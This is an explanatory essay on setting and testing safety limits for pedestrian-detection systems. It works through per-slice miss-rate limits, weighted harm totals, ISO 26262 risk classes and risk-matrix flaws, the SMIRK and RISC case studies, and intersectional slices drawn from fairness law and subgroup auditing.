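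A worst-group target can fail to distinguish between models. Detectors B and D both have a worst rate of 4%, although B is far better by day. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimises the highest error rate, then the second highest, and so on, which would favour B. Training for a worst-group target may also change little. *OxonFair* (2024) notes that when an ordinary model is already optimal for its worst group, methods that minimise that group's error produce much the same model. A large network that makes no errors on its training data is already optimal for its worst group on that data, however badly it does on new images of the same group.

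Diana and colleagues also offer a version that is almost the safety target:

minimise the overall error rate, subject to mₖ ≤ γ for every group *k*

In their version, developers choose γ by looking at what the models can achieve, and may relax it if a small increase greatly improves overall accuracy. A safety limit depends instead on how much harm is tolerable. It may be lower than any available model can reach, in which case nobody should deploy the system. A worst-group target, by contrast, always selects a model, even if every candidate is dangerous.

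Mittelstadt and colleagues reach a similar position in their work on fairness. They propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum level of performance for every group. In their test on US census data, raising the minimum selection rate raised women's rate until it matched men's, and then raised both together. For the same reduction in the gap, accuracy fell more than it did under ordinary parity.

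Developers also need to limit false positives, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would meet any limit on miss rate in every slice. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept extra false alarms for disadvantaged patients, provided that hospitals pay for the follow-up scans. Those scans can correct a false alarm, but a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a crash that can't be undone.

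### Fixed limits in practice: SMIRK

SMIRK, a simulated braking system from 2022, shows how such limits work and where they can fail. Borg and colleagues set numerical requirements before testing. This table compares four of these requirements with the results on the independent test set, for the detector alone and for the detector with the filter that rejects unfamiliar input.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
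|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The filter corrected that but increased misses within 50 metres almost 18-fold. Because the limit was 7%, the developers could accept this increase and declare every requirement met.

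As written, the fourth limit requires 99% of sequences to be free of repeated misses, which allows 1% to have them, but the developers judged the results against 3%. The complete system had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it met the 3% limit but not the written requirement.

The developers took the 93% figure from an example in AMLAS, a published method for building safety cases for machine learning, and then checked by testing that it suited SMIRK. Their choice also had little to do with pedestrians' risk of death.

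They reported results for the whole test set and eight slices, some chosen for technical reasons and others for fairness. These are the miss rates:

| Slice | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |
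| Men | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Women | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The developers set numerical limits for all pedestrians within a given distance, but not for each slice. They did check children separately, calling them the most troublesome slice. With the filter on, the system missed 0.81% of children within 50 metres, well inside the limit.

The slice at the edge of the picture was more troublesome, because it would have failed the 7% limit with or without the filter, had the limit applied to it. These pedestrians were almost certainly close to the car, since without the filter the detector missed 165 of them, the same number it missed within 50 metres. The developers recorded the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour and called it expected, because detectors are known to struggle with partly hidden people. That explains the miss rate but doesn't show that it is safe. Their simulated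 driving tests are better evidence of safety, although 25 scenarios can't cover many of the ways a pedestrian might step into view.

### What comparisons add to limits

The gap between men and women in SMIRK's results is a good reason to keep comparing slices. Both rates are below 7%, so an engineer who checked only the limits might not have investigated further. Investigating the gap would lead the engineer to the test set's only man, the construction worker whose clothes triggered the filter, and to an obvious remedy.

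It also reveals a breach that the developers' report doesn't mention. Within 50 metres, the complete system missed a pedestrian in 2,927 images. Children account for 249 of these and the woman for at most 87, her total at all distances, so at least 2,591 showed the man, a construction worker. Each type of pedestrian appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the miss rate for the construction worker was about 9%, above the 7% limit. The pooled rate of 3.2% hid this because the other two types were much easier for the system to detect.

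Comparing slices also helps when every slice meets its limit. A limit gives a manufacturer no reason to do better. The rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable does give one, but someone has to establish what is practicable. If a system misses 0.1% of women and 3.8% of men in otherwise identical scenes, its developers will find it hard to argue that 3.8% is the best they can do.

A final reason is that a low total can still be unfair. Developers of driverless cars often aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning less risk than human drivers pose. Koopman and Widen write that Waymo and Cruise both promoted this as their main safety criterion. Suppose such cars cut annual deaths in a city from 100 to 70, with deaths falling from 80 to 40 among people in cars but rising from 20 to 30 among pedestrians. The balance is positive, but some of the risk has shifted from passengers to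 pedestrians. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends that a risk target take account of whether vulnerable road users face more risk than before.

Koopman and Widen note that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acts on patterns of crashes and has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces risk overall. One of its investigations concerned a driver-assistance system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one, and a good record on empty motorways would not have offset those crashes.

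The risk can also concentrate in one place. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and 11 of them happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the district is among the busiest in the country for emergency services, so robotaxis would get in the way more often there even if they drove no worse than elsewhere. Adjusting for the number of emergency calls might remove the gap. People waiting for an ambulance in the Tenderloin would still face more delays from robotaxis than people in other districts, and a company that knew this could test its cars somewhere else.

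## How should severity and exposure count?

Fairness tables usually give every error of one type the same weight. The Gender Shades audit counted each wrong gender label as one error, regardless of who was in the photograph or how a customer might use the label. This suits auditors who want to compare groups on the same mistake and often don't know how customers will use the product. It also treats an error as equally important whoever it affects, a sensible default when the question is fairness.

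Safety assessors need to set a stricter limit for a slice where misses do more harm. They also need exposure to estimate the total harm, but rarity is usually a bad reason to relax a slice's limit. Someone crossing a dark road is in as much danger whether the car meets one such person a day or one a year.

### Adding up the harm

An assessor can combine exposure, miss rates and severity in one sum:

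expected harm = sum over all slices of (exposure × miss rate × severity)

In the invented example below, exposure is each slice's share of the pedestrians a car meets. Severity is the harm a miss does, relative to missing an adult by day. The last two columns show figures per 10,000 pedestrians.

| Slice | Exposure | Miss rate | Severity | Misses | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 0.90 | 2% | 1 | 180 | 180 |
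| Adults at night | 0.08 | 5% | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Children by day | 0.018 | 10% | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Children at night | 0.002 | 30% | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Total | 1 | 2.44% | | 244 | 438 |

Children at night account for 2.5% of the misses and 11% of the weighted harm. Weighting more than quadruples their share, but that share is still the smallest of the four slices.

Suppose a software update raises the miss rate for children at night from 30% to 60% and cuts the rate for adults by day from 2% to 1.4%. The harm to children at night rises from 48 to 96, the harm to adults by day falls from 180 to 126, and the total falls from 438 to 432. The developers could report an improvement, although the car now fails to detect most of the children it meets at night.

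A higher severity score wouldn't solve the problem. With a score of 10 instead of 8 for children at night, the same update would raise the total from 450 to 456, so the assessor would notice. But if the developers cut the adult daytime rate slightly further, to 1.3%, the total would drop to 447 and the assessor would miss the change again. In any weighted total, a large gain in a common slice can offset a disaster in a rare one, so the total can't replace a limit on each slice.

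The total can also be wrong because each slice's figures are averages. Suppose half the adults at night are on slow streets, where the miss rate is 2% and the severity is 1, and half are on fast roads, where the rate is 8% and the severity is 5. The averages are 5% and 3, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 0.15 units of harm per pedestrian. The true figure is

(0.5 × 2% × 1) + (0.5 × 8% × 5) = 0.21

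which is 40% higher, because the detector misses people most often where a miss does most harm. An assessor who suspects this should split the slice by speed.

A full estimate would need a second sum for false positives, since braking hard for nothing has its own exposure and severity.

### How ISO 26262 combines its classes

Car engineers seldom have exact figures when they assess hazards early in a project, so ISO 26262 has them choose classes instead. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the classes to a system that keeps a car in its lane. The frequencies in the exposure column are examples from an annex to the standard.

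| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | Difficult or impossible to control |
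| 4 | (no class) | Almost every drive | (no class) |

Controllability is the chance that the people involved, including the driver and anyone near the car, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. For example, a pedestrian could jump out of the way.

Engineers look up the three classes in a table to find the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with higher levels requiring more rigorous development. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that the table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

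If a car fails to brake for an adult on a city street by day, and neither the driver nor the pedestrian can react in time, the failure is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability. These add up to 10, which gives level D. If most drivers encounter a child crossing in the dark only a few times a year, the same failure there is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives level B. S3 covers any death, so both cases have the same severity rating, and the level is lower only because the situation is rarer.

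To guard against this, the standard has engineers assess each hazard in many situations and give it the highest level found in any of them. The braking function in the example would therefore have to meet level D everywhere, even if the rating for children at night was low. Becker and colleagues used this method for 48 driving situations.

Their results also show how much controllability matters. When the lane-keeping system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, the hazard is level B if the driver is paying attention and D if the driver is not. For the most automated cars, which may have no steering wheel, they always chose C3. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes supporting the controllability class with evidence from fault-injection tests and observer studies, while keeping the standard's table.

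An ASIL doesn't specify an allowable miss rate, so engineers have to get that limit from somewhere else. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so Becker and colleagues left out perception failures, such as those caused by poor lighting. A different standard, ISO 21448, applies when the electronics work properly but the detector still misses a child in the dark, as Werling, Faller and colleagues explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025). Engineers can still use the classes to judge how much a miss matters in each slice.

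### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

It is tempting to give each factor a rank and multiply the ranks. Here are the four slices again, with each factor ranked from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest):

| Slice | Exposure rank | Miss rate rank | Severity rank | Product of ranks | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 180 |
| Adults at night | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 120 |
| Children by day | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 90 |
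| Children at night | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 48 |

The slice with the most harm now has the lowest score because the ranks preserve the order of the figures but not the distances between them. Exposure falls 11-fold between rank 4 and rank 3, while severity only triples between rank 1 and rank 2. The result is an accident of the ranking, though it might please someone who wants to protect children. Another set of figures could just as easily give children the lowest score.

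Krisper gives an example of two fuel leaks, taken from earlier work by Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small leak gets a medium risk rating and the large one a high rating. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

Many engineers use failure mode and effects analysis, multiplying ranks for severity, occurrence and detection to get a "risk priority number". If the ranks run from 1 to 10, a rare but fatal failure (10 × 2 × 5) can score 100, the same as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5). The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses such numbers for proton therapy, acknowledges that many combinations can give the same number and that "twice the risk"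 has no formal meaning on this scale.

Adding ranks, as ISO 26262 in effect does, is easier to defend. If each step on every scale multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, adding ranks would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Krisper describes the standard's scales as logarithmic but objects to adding ranks too. The steps are uneven, since the jump from "once a month" to "almost every drive" is much bigger than the one from "a few times a year" to "once a month", yet each adds one to the sum.

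Classes also create borderline cases, and Krisper notes that the decision in such a case can move a hazard from level D to level C and halve the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to argue for the lower class. Exposure is the easiest class to argue about, because engineers can measure it either by how often a situation occurs or by how much driving time it takes up. A car might pass a school on almost every drive but spend less than 1% of its driving time there.

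Engineers should use measured rates instead of ranks when they have them. If they have only rough guesses, a range such as "between one in a hundred and one in a thousand" gives more information than a class number.

### Choosing what to test: the RISC protocol

Engineers use weights to choose what to test, to set limits and to summarise results. A weight that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another.

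The protocol that Hüger published in August 2026, called RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage), is for choosing what to test. Checking images by hand is slow, so an engineer with time for 200 images would like to pick the ones most likely to expose dangerous failures. The weight of each slice is proportional to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Detectability is how easily the engineer expects the system to notice the hazard. Dividing by it replaces the harm formula's measured miss rate with a guess, which makes sense before anyone has run the test. Overreliance is the risk that good average performance will lead people to trust the system too much in that condition.

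Hüger tried the protocol on pedestrian detection as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, proposed slices. Hüger reviewed them and kept six that a program could tag. A slice for people at crosswalks dropped out because the program couldn't tag it reliably.
2. The program tagged 1,000 street images. It used brightness, contrast and sharpness to find night, glare and blur. For the other slices it used the output of a small detector, such as the height of the boxes it drew around people.
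3. Each image's risk score was the sum of the weights of its slices. The protocol also allows an extra term for signs of uncertainty.
4. The 200 images with the highest scores formed the test set. Hüger compared it with 200 random images and with 200 that simple hand-written rules had picked.

| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 images | Random 200 | Hand-written rules 200 | Highest-risk 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
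| Person close to a vehicle (possible occlusion) | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| Night | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant person | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

The main result was that the share of images with a "critical failure" rose from 34.0% in the random set to 98.5% in the highest-risk set, compared with 35.0% for the hand-written rules. A second measure, which weights each critical failure by the image's risk score, rose from 7.56% to 27.81%.

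The definition of a critical failure makes the improvement much less impressive. An image counts as one only if it belongs to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and had a risk score of zero, so they couldn't count. Even if the detector had missed a pedestrian in every image, a random set would have averaged only about 37% critical failures. The highest-risk set contained only images that belonged to a slice, so it could have reached 100%.

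A typical random set of 200 would include about 73 images that could count. The actual set had 68 critical failures, which suggests that the detector missed somebody in roughly 93% of the eligible images. If Hüger had ignored the weights and picked 200 images at random from the 366 with any tag, the result would probably also have been about 93%. The weights seem to have added only around five percentage points. The detector was also so weak that almost any image with several pedestrians would contain a miss.

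The definition may also exclude some of the worst failures. Three of the six tags depended on the detector's output, so if the detector found nobody in an image, the image scored zero unless it was dark, blurred or full of glare. Missing a child on a clear day might therefore not count as a critical failure. Hüger used human annotations to decide which pedestrians the detector had missed, but an image with no tag still scored zero.

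The protocol found many more images with small people or possible occlusion, which would be useful to an engineer investigating those conditions. But the weights picked none of the three glare images, all of which the hand-written rules picked. An image with only glare scored 0.11, and the 249 images with small people, which each scored at least 0.15, were enough to fill all 200 places.

Night had the opposite problem. Its weight was high, but there were only two night images to choose from, so no weight could have produced a useful night test. An engineer in this position has to collect more images. Hüger suggests reserving some places in the test set for each slice, which would have kept the glare images in, and recommends stating which slices still have too little evidence.

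Hüger explains that glare and blur received low weights because they were less frequent in the 1,000 images. This confuses exposure in use with frequency in a dataset. A condition that the data collectors neglected gets a low weight, so engineers continue to neglect it in testing. The explanation also doesn't fit the figures well, since blur was almost four times as common as crowds but had a lower weight. The frequency of blur was arbitrary too, because the program labelled the least sharp 10% of images as blurred. Hüger publishes the final weights but not the ratings for severity, exposure, detectability and overreliance behind them, so readers can't tell how much each rating mattered.

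A fairer comparison would count every image in which the detector missed a pedestrian who was in danger, whether or not the image was tagged. Even then, the results would measure how well the protocol finds failures, not how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### Setting limits

Werling and colleagues describe how weights can produce a limit. BMW used their method to develop and gain approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. For situations that arise suddenly, they calculate

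injury rate = rate of the situation × chance that the system fails × chance of a collision × chance of injury

This is the harm formula with one more factor, the chance that a failure leads to a collision. The simpler formula is accurate only if that chance is the same in every slice or the severity scores already include it.

To set a limit, the engineers decide how much injury they will tolerate from a situation and solve for the chance of failure. In one example, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. This happens once every 50 hours, a car that doesn't react will certainly hit the vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the engineers will tolerate one death per billion hours from this situation, the highest acceptable chance of failure is

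0.000000001 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.0000005

or one failure in two million encounters. Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, but the method clearly connects a limit to a tolerable amount of harm, which SMIRK's borrowed 93% accuracy figure didn't.

The same calculation can justify setting no limit at all. In another example, a tree falls into the gap between the car and the one in front, which they estimate would happen about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted, severe injuries would occur less than once per billion hours, so they accept the risk without requiring the system to respond.

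That reasoning is reasonable for falling trees but dangerous when a slice consists of particular people. Suppose an engineer allowed each of the four slices in the first table 100 units of harm per 10,000 pedestrians. The highest acceptable miss rate would be 1.1% for adults by day but 62.5% for children at night, because the car meets so few of them.

If the engineer instead limits the harm per encounter, exposure drops out. Requiring miss rate × severity to be at most 0.05 gives these limits:

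| Slice | Limit with equal harm budgets | Limit with equal harm per encounter | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 1.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Adults at night | 4.2% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Children by day | 11.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Children at night | 62.5% | 0.6% | 30% |

The two methods rank the slices in opposite order. Both children's slices pass when harm budgets are equal but fail by a wide margin when harm per encounter must be equal.

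The tree and the children differ in how exposure is distributed. A tree could fall in front of anybody, so each person's risk is tiny. The average driver may also rarely see a road worker in reflective clothing, but the worker stands beside traffic on every shift. ISO 26262 describes exposure from the driver's side. To judge whether a rare slice is safe, an engineer should also work out how often the same people are in it, much as Britain's limits on individual risk apply to what one worker faces in a year.

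The limit on total harm should still account for exposure, because a small risk that millions of people face every day can kill many of them. Exposure can also justify a stricter limit for a common slice.

Werling and colleagues also let engineers move parts of the overall risk budget between situations as they learn how well the system performs. This is practical during development, but good results in one situation can then loosen the limit in another. Setting a maximum for each slice in advance would limit how much risk could be shifted to it.

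### Summarising without trading deaths for bruises

A weighted total can help an engineer compare two versions of a system, provided that both meet every per-slice limit. But it requires deciding how many less severe injuries count as much as a more severe one. If a death is weighted 100 and a minor injury 1, a version that causes one more death but 101 fewer minor injuries than the other gets the better score.

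Werling and colleagues avoid this by keeping separate totals for injuries of any kind, severe or fatal injuries, and deaths. In their illustrative figures for human drivers, a billion hours of driving produce 900 injuries, of which 150 are severe or fatal, including 10 deaths. The automated system must do better than human drivers on each total by a safety margin. Fewer minor injuries therefore can't compensate for more deaths, and nobody has to decide how many minor injuries are equivalent to a death.

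The three totals still combine all situations, so an assessor would need to check them alongside the limits for each slice.

### Who should choose the ratings?

Manufacturers' own engineers usually rate the hazards. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that ISO 26262 ratings vary between raters, and even when the same person repeats the exercise. The German car industry association has published statistics on how often drivers meet various situations, but these don't eliminate the variation because raters still have to decide which situation theirs resembles. The paper recommends choosing the more pessimistic class.

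Language models could help with this work, but it would still require judgement. *SAFARI* (2026) tests them on hazard analysis and compares them with a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity class whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules did better than 12 of the 18 model configurations on severity but worse than all 18 on exposure, which the rules based mainly on the type of road.

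Some fairness researchers have begun to rate severity too. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from safety engineering to decisions such as hiring. Analysts draw a diagram of the process, look for points where it could treat people unfairly, and rate each hazard for impact and likelihood. Impact has five levels, from "none" to "critical", and likelihood has four, from "rare" to "systemic". A matrix combines the two ratings into an overall risk.

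They tried the method on hiring at two organisations and found 15 hazards at an international machinery manufacturer and 14 at a Swiss university school. For example, a job description might be tailored to a favoured candidate, or tired reviewers might judge later applications differently. Two analysts worked separately before comparing notes, and only 7 of the manufacturer's 15 hazards and 6 of the school's 14 appeared on both lists. If analysts miss so many of the hazards their colleagues find, carefully rating the ones they did find can't make the analysis complete.

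The matrix has the same weaknesses as other ranked scales. It rates both a rare critical hazard and a systemic minor one as medium risks. The scales also overlap, because the definition of "critical" impact includes "systemic unfairness" and "systemic" is also the top level of likelihood. Broccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the ratings or tested their reliability. In these two cases the ratings made little practical difference, because the analysts proposed a remedy for every hazard.

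The method could still add information that fairness audits lack. An error rate by group measures how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but not how much a rejection harms them, which could range from a lost afternoon to a lost career. An auditor could rate the impact of each kind of error and report the rating alongside the measured rates, without multiplying the two.

Some severity scores also contain moral judgements that engineers have no special authority to make. The score of 5 for missing a child by day, against 1 for an adult, could mean that children suffer worse injuries in the same collision, or that a child's death matters more than an adult's. Crash data could test only the first claim. Whoever sets the score should say which they mean, settle on the score before seeing the test results, and check whether other reasonable scores would change the decision. In the first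 example, raising the score for children at night from 8 to 10 turned an apparent improvement into a deterioration.

The people at risk should also have a say. In the two hiring cases, researchers rated the hazards and human resources staff commented on them, but no job applicants took part. Road workers could tell a car manufacturer what they wear and how many nights a year they spend beside moving traffic. An engineer can't learn either of these from how often the average driver sees road workers.

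## What happens when slices are combined?

A car can brake well at night, and brake well by day for people in reflective clothing, yet fail to detect a road worker in reflective clothing at night. Separate results for night and for clothing may not reveal this failure, because it occurs only when the two are combined. Fairness researchers who combine groups cite a lawsuit against General Motors that was about the same problem.

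### The case against General Motors

Five Black women sued General Motors over its policy of laying off the newest workers first. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. Other women made seats and upholstery there, but none of them was Black. The company then hired 154 Black women in four years, 137 of them in 1973. In January 1974 it cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off about a quarter of all workers, including every Black woman in production.

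A year before the appeal, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the women in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976). It reasoned that the company had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the seniority system did not perpetuate discrimination against women. It accepted that they had a race claim but wanted them to join another lawsuit on that subject. The court said they could allege either kind of discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The judge feared that new protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

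The appeals court did not fully agree with this reasoning, though it upheld part of the ruling on other grounds. Mitchell and colleagues describe the case as being about white secretaries and Black factory workers, which doesn't match the facts in the appeal. Their statistical point still holds, because the company's hiring of white women did not show how it treated Black women.

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argues that the district court in effect treated white women as the standard victims of sex discrimination and Black men as the standard victims of race discrimination. It therefore protected Black women only where their experience matched that of one of these groups. Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, can cause an accident. A Black woman might face the same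 discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, both together, or a kind that neither group faces.

Dividing data also produces smaller groups, in which a disparity is harder to establish. Crenshaw describes an example, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which the courts would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only the figures for Black women. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from such a small shortfall.

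US courts still disagree about claims that combine grounds of discrimination, such as race and sex, and the Supreme Court has never ruled directly on them. *Lam's Legacy*, an article in the California Law Review, describes a 1994 appeal by a Vietnamese woman whom a law school had refused to hire. The lower court had dismissed her case because the school had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. The appeals court reversed the dismissal and criticised the "almost mathematical treatment" of racism and sexism as separate elements.

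### How single-factor results miss a failure

In this invented example, a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in three of the four combinations of light and clothing, and 40% in the fourth.

| | Ordinary clothes | Reflective clothing | All clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 38 of 1,900 (2%) | 158 of 7,900 (2.0%) |
| Night | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 2,100 (3.8%) |
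| Day and night | 160 of 8,000 (2%) | 78 of 2,000 (3.9%) | 238 of 10,000 (2.4%) |

If the limit for each slice were 5%, the detector would pass for day, night, ordinary clothes and reflective clothing. Only one in 21 of the people at night wears reflective clothing, so their results barely affect the rate for night. They are also a small share of the people in reflective clothing, so they barely affect that rate either.

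A reader with only the totals could not work out the missing figure, because the totals are consistent with any number of misses from 0 to 78 among the 100 people in reflective clothing at night.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a more extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Suppose a population divides evenly by race and gender, and a program approves every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and note that it can happen by accident.

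### From four cells to 65,536

The judge in St. Louis was right that combinations multiply quickly. This is less of a problem for a court, which has to consider only the combination a plaintiff brings to it. Safety engineers have to choose which combinations to examine, because they are trying to find problems before a crash gives anyone grounds to sue.

| Scheme | Calculation | Cells |
|---|---|---|
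| Two factors with two levels each, as in Gender Shades | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| NIST's regions of birth, age groups and sexes | 5 × 5 × 2 | 50 |
| Eight driving factors with four levels each | 4⁸ | 65,536 |

With 50 cells, an evaluator can still calculate a rate for each. NIST does this, so it can compare women with men of the same age group and region. It then combines the 25 female-to-male ratios into one by taking their geometric mean, the 25th root of their product. This can again hide a bad combination. If women and men had the same false match rate in 24 comparisons, and the women's rate were 100 times the men's in the 25th, the summary ratio would be only 1.2. NIST also publishes the worst of the 50 rates, which would be more likely to expose the problem.

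The eight driving factors might be these:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, low sun, lit street at night, unlit road at night |
| Weather | Dry, rain, dense fog, snow |
| Car's speed | Up to 20 km/h, 20–40, 40–60, over 60 |
| Distance | Up to 20 m, 20–40, 40–60, over 60 |
| Person | Adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle |
| Clothing | Light, dark, mixed, reflective |
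| Occlusion | None, legs hidden, upper body hidden, mostly hidden |
| Movement | Still, crossing slowly, crossing fast, moving along the road |

A test set with 100 pedestrians in every cell would need about 6.6 million pedestrians. There are more slices than cells because a slice can leave some factors open, as "children at night" does with six of them. Each factor has five options, its four levels or "any", which makes 5⁸ − 1 = 390,624 slices.

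Speed, distance and light vary continuously, so the engineer also has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. Wide bands can hide a failure that occurs only between 38 and 42 metres, but narrowing them so that each factor has eight levels instead of four would raise the number of cells to 16.8 million.

Conditions also change during an encounter. At 50 km/h, a car crosses a 20-metre distance band in 1.4 seconds, and in that time a child hidden behind a van can step into view. The encounter passes through several cells, so the engineer needs a rule for where to count it. One sensible rule is to use the cell it was in at the last moment when braking could have prevented a collision. Fairness auditors rarely need such a rule, because a job applicant's race and age don't change while a program processes the application.

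### Choosing a short list

The simplest approach is to choose a few combinations in advance. New York's law on hiring tools, for example, requires results for race and sex combined. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing groups based on a model's intended use and who is most vulnerable in that setting.

A hazard analysis can give reasons to test particular pairs of slices together. Reflective strips shine when headlamps light them against a dark background, so an engineer should test clothing and light together. Low sun is worse on a wet road, which reflects it into the camera, so the engineer should also test light and weather together.

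A short list takes little effort to test and is easy to interpret, because the engineer decides what to look for before seeing the results. But people have to think of each combination, and New York's list, for example, leaves out age and disability.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues let a program search for the combination instead. The auditor starts with a system's decisions, the protected attributes of the people concerned, and a defined family of groups, such as every group that one can describe by joining attributes with "and". The task is to find a group for which

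group's share of the population × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate

exceeds a chosen tolerance, or to report that there is no such group.

The family of groups has to be limited. If any set of people could count as a group, an auditor could define a group as the people an imperfect system got wrong, and report that the system fails everyone in it.

With a few attributes, a computer can check every group, and it could easily go through all 390,624 slices in the driving example. But each additional factor with four levels multiplies the number of slices by five, so 20 such factors would give about 95 trillion.

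A cleverer search can't always avoid this growth. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to "weak agnostic learning", which means finding a rule that predicts outcomes at least slightly better than guessing, whenever the family of rules being searched contains a good enough one. A program treats Black women differently exactly when knowing that someone is a Black woman helps to predict whom it rejects. A fast method for either problem would therefore give a fast method for the other. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve the learning problem quickly on all possible data, even for simple rules that join attributes with "and", so no method can audit quickly on all possible data either.

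This result is about the worst possible data, and ordinary methods often do well on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still describes the problem as hard in the worst case but tractable with standard techniques.

Kearns and colleagues tried their approach on 1,994 US communities, using 18 attributes related mainly to race. One program trained a model to predict which communities had high crime. Another used regression to look for the group with the worst disparity in false positives, and the first then adjusted the model to reduce it. Thousands of rounds produced a range of models. The most accurate had an error rate of about 12% and a disparity score of 0.025. Removing the measured disparity raised the error rate to about 21%, still better than the 30% from always predicting low crime. These results come from the same data used for training, so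 they don't show how well the models would work on new communities.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same researchers then trained models on four datasets to be fair on each attribute separately. The models still treated some combined groups substantially unfairly.

The score's main drawback for safety is that it multiplies the gap by the group's size. In the table of light and clothing, people in reflective clothing at night are 1% of the pedestrians, and their miss rate is about 38 percentage points above the overall rate. Their score is 0.01 × 0.38 = 0.0038. A group containing half of all pedestrians, with a gap of one percentage point, would score 0.005, so the search would return that group instead.

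Kearns and colleagues have good reason to use this weighting, since nobody can reliably estimate the rates of very small groups. A safety engineer could keep the search but score each slice that has a minimum number of cases by how far it exceeds its own limit. A search that finds no dangerous slice is weak support for a safety case unless the program checked every slice, because it may have missed one.

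### Covering every pair

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem with programs that have many settings. In combinatorial testing, they make sure every pair or trio of settings appears together in at least one test.

This requires far fewer tests. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight driving factors, and each choice has 16 pairs of levels, which makes 448 pairs in all. Each test sets all eight factors, so it covers 28 pairs. At least 16 tests are needed, and a standard experimental design covers every pair twice in 32 tests.

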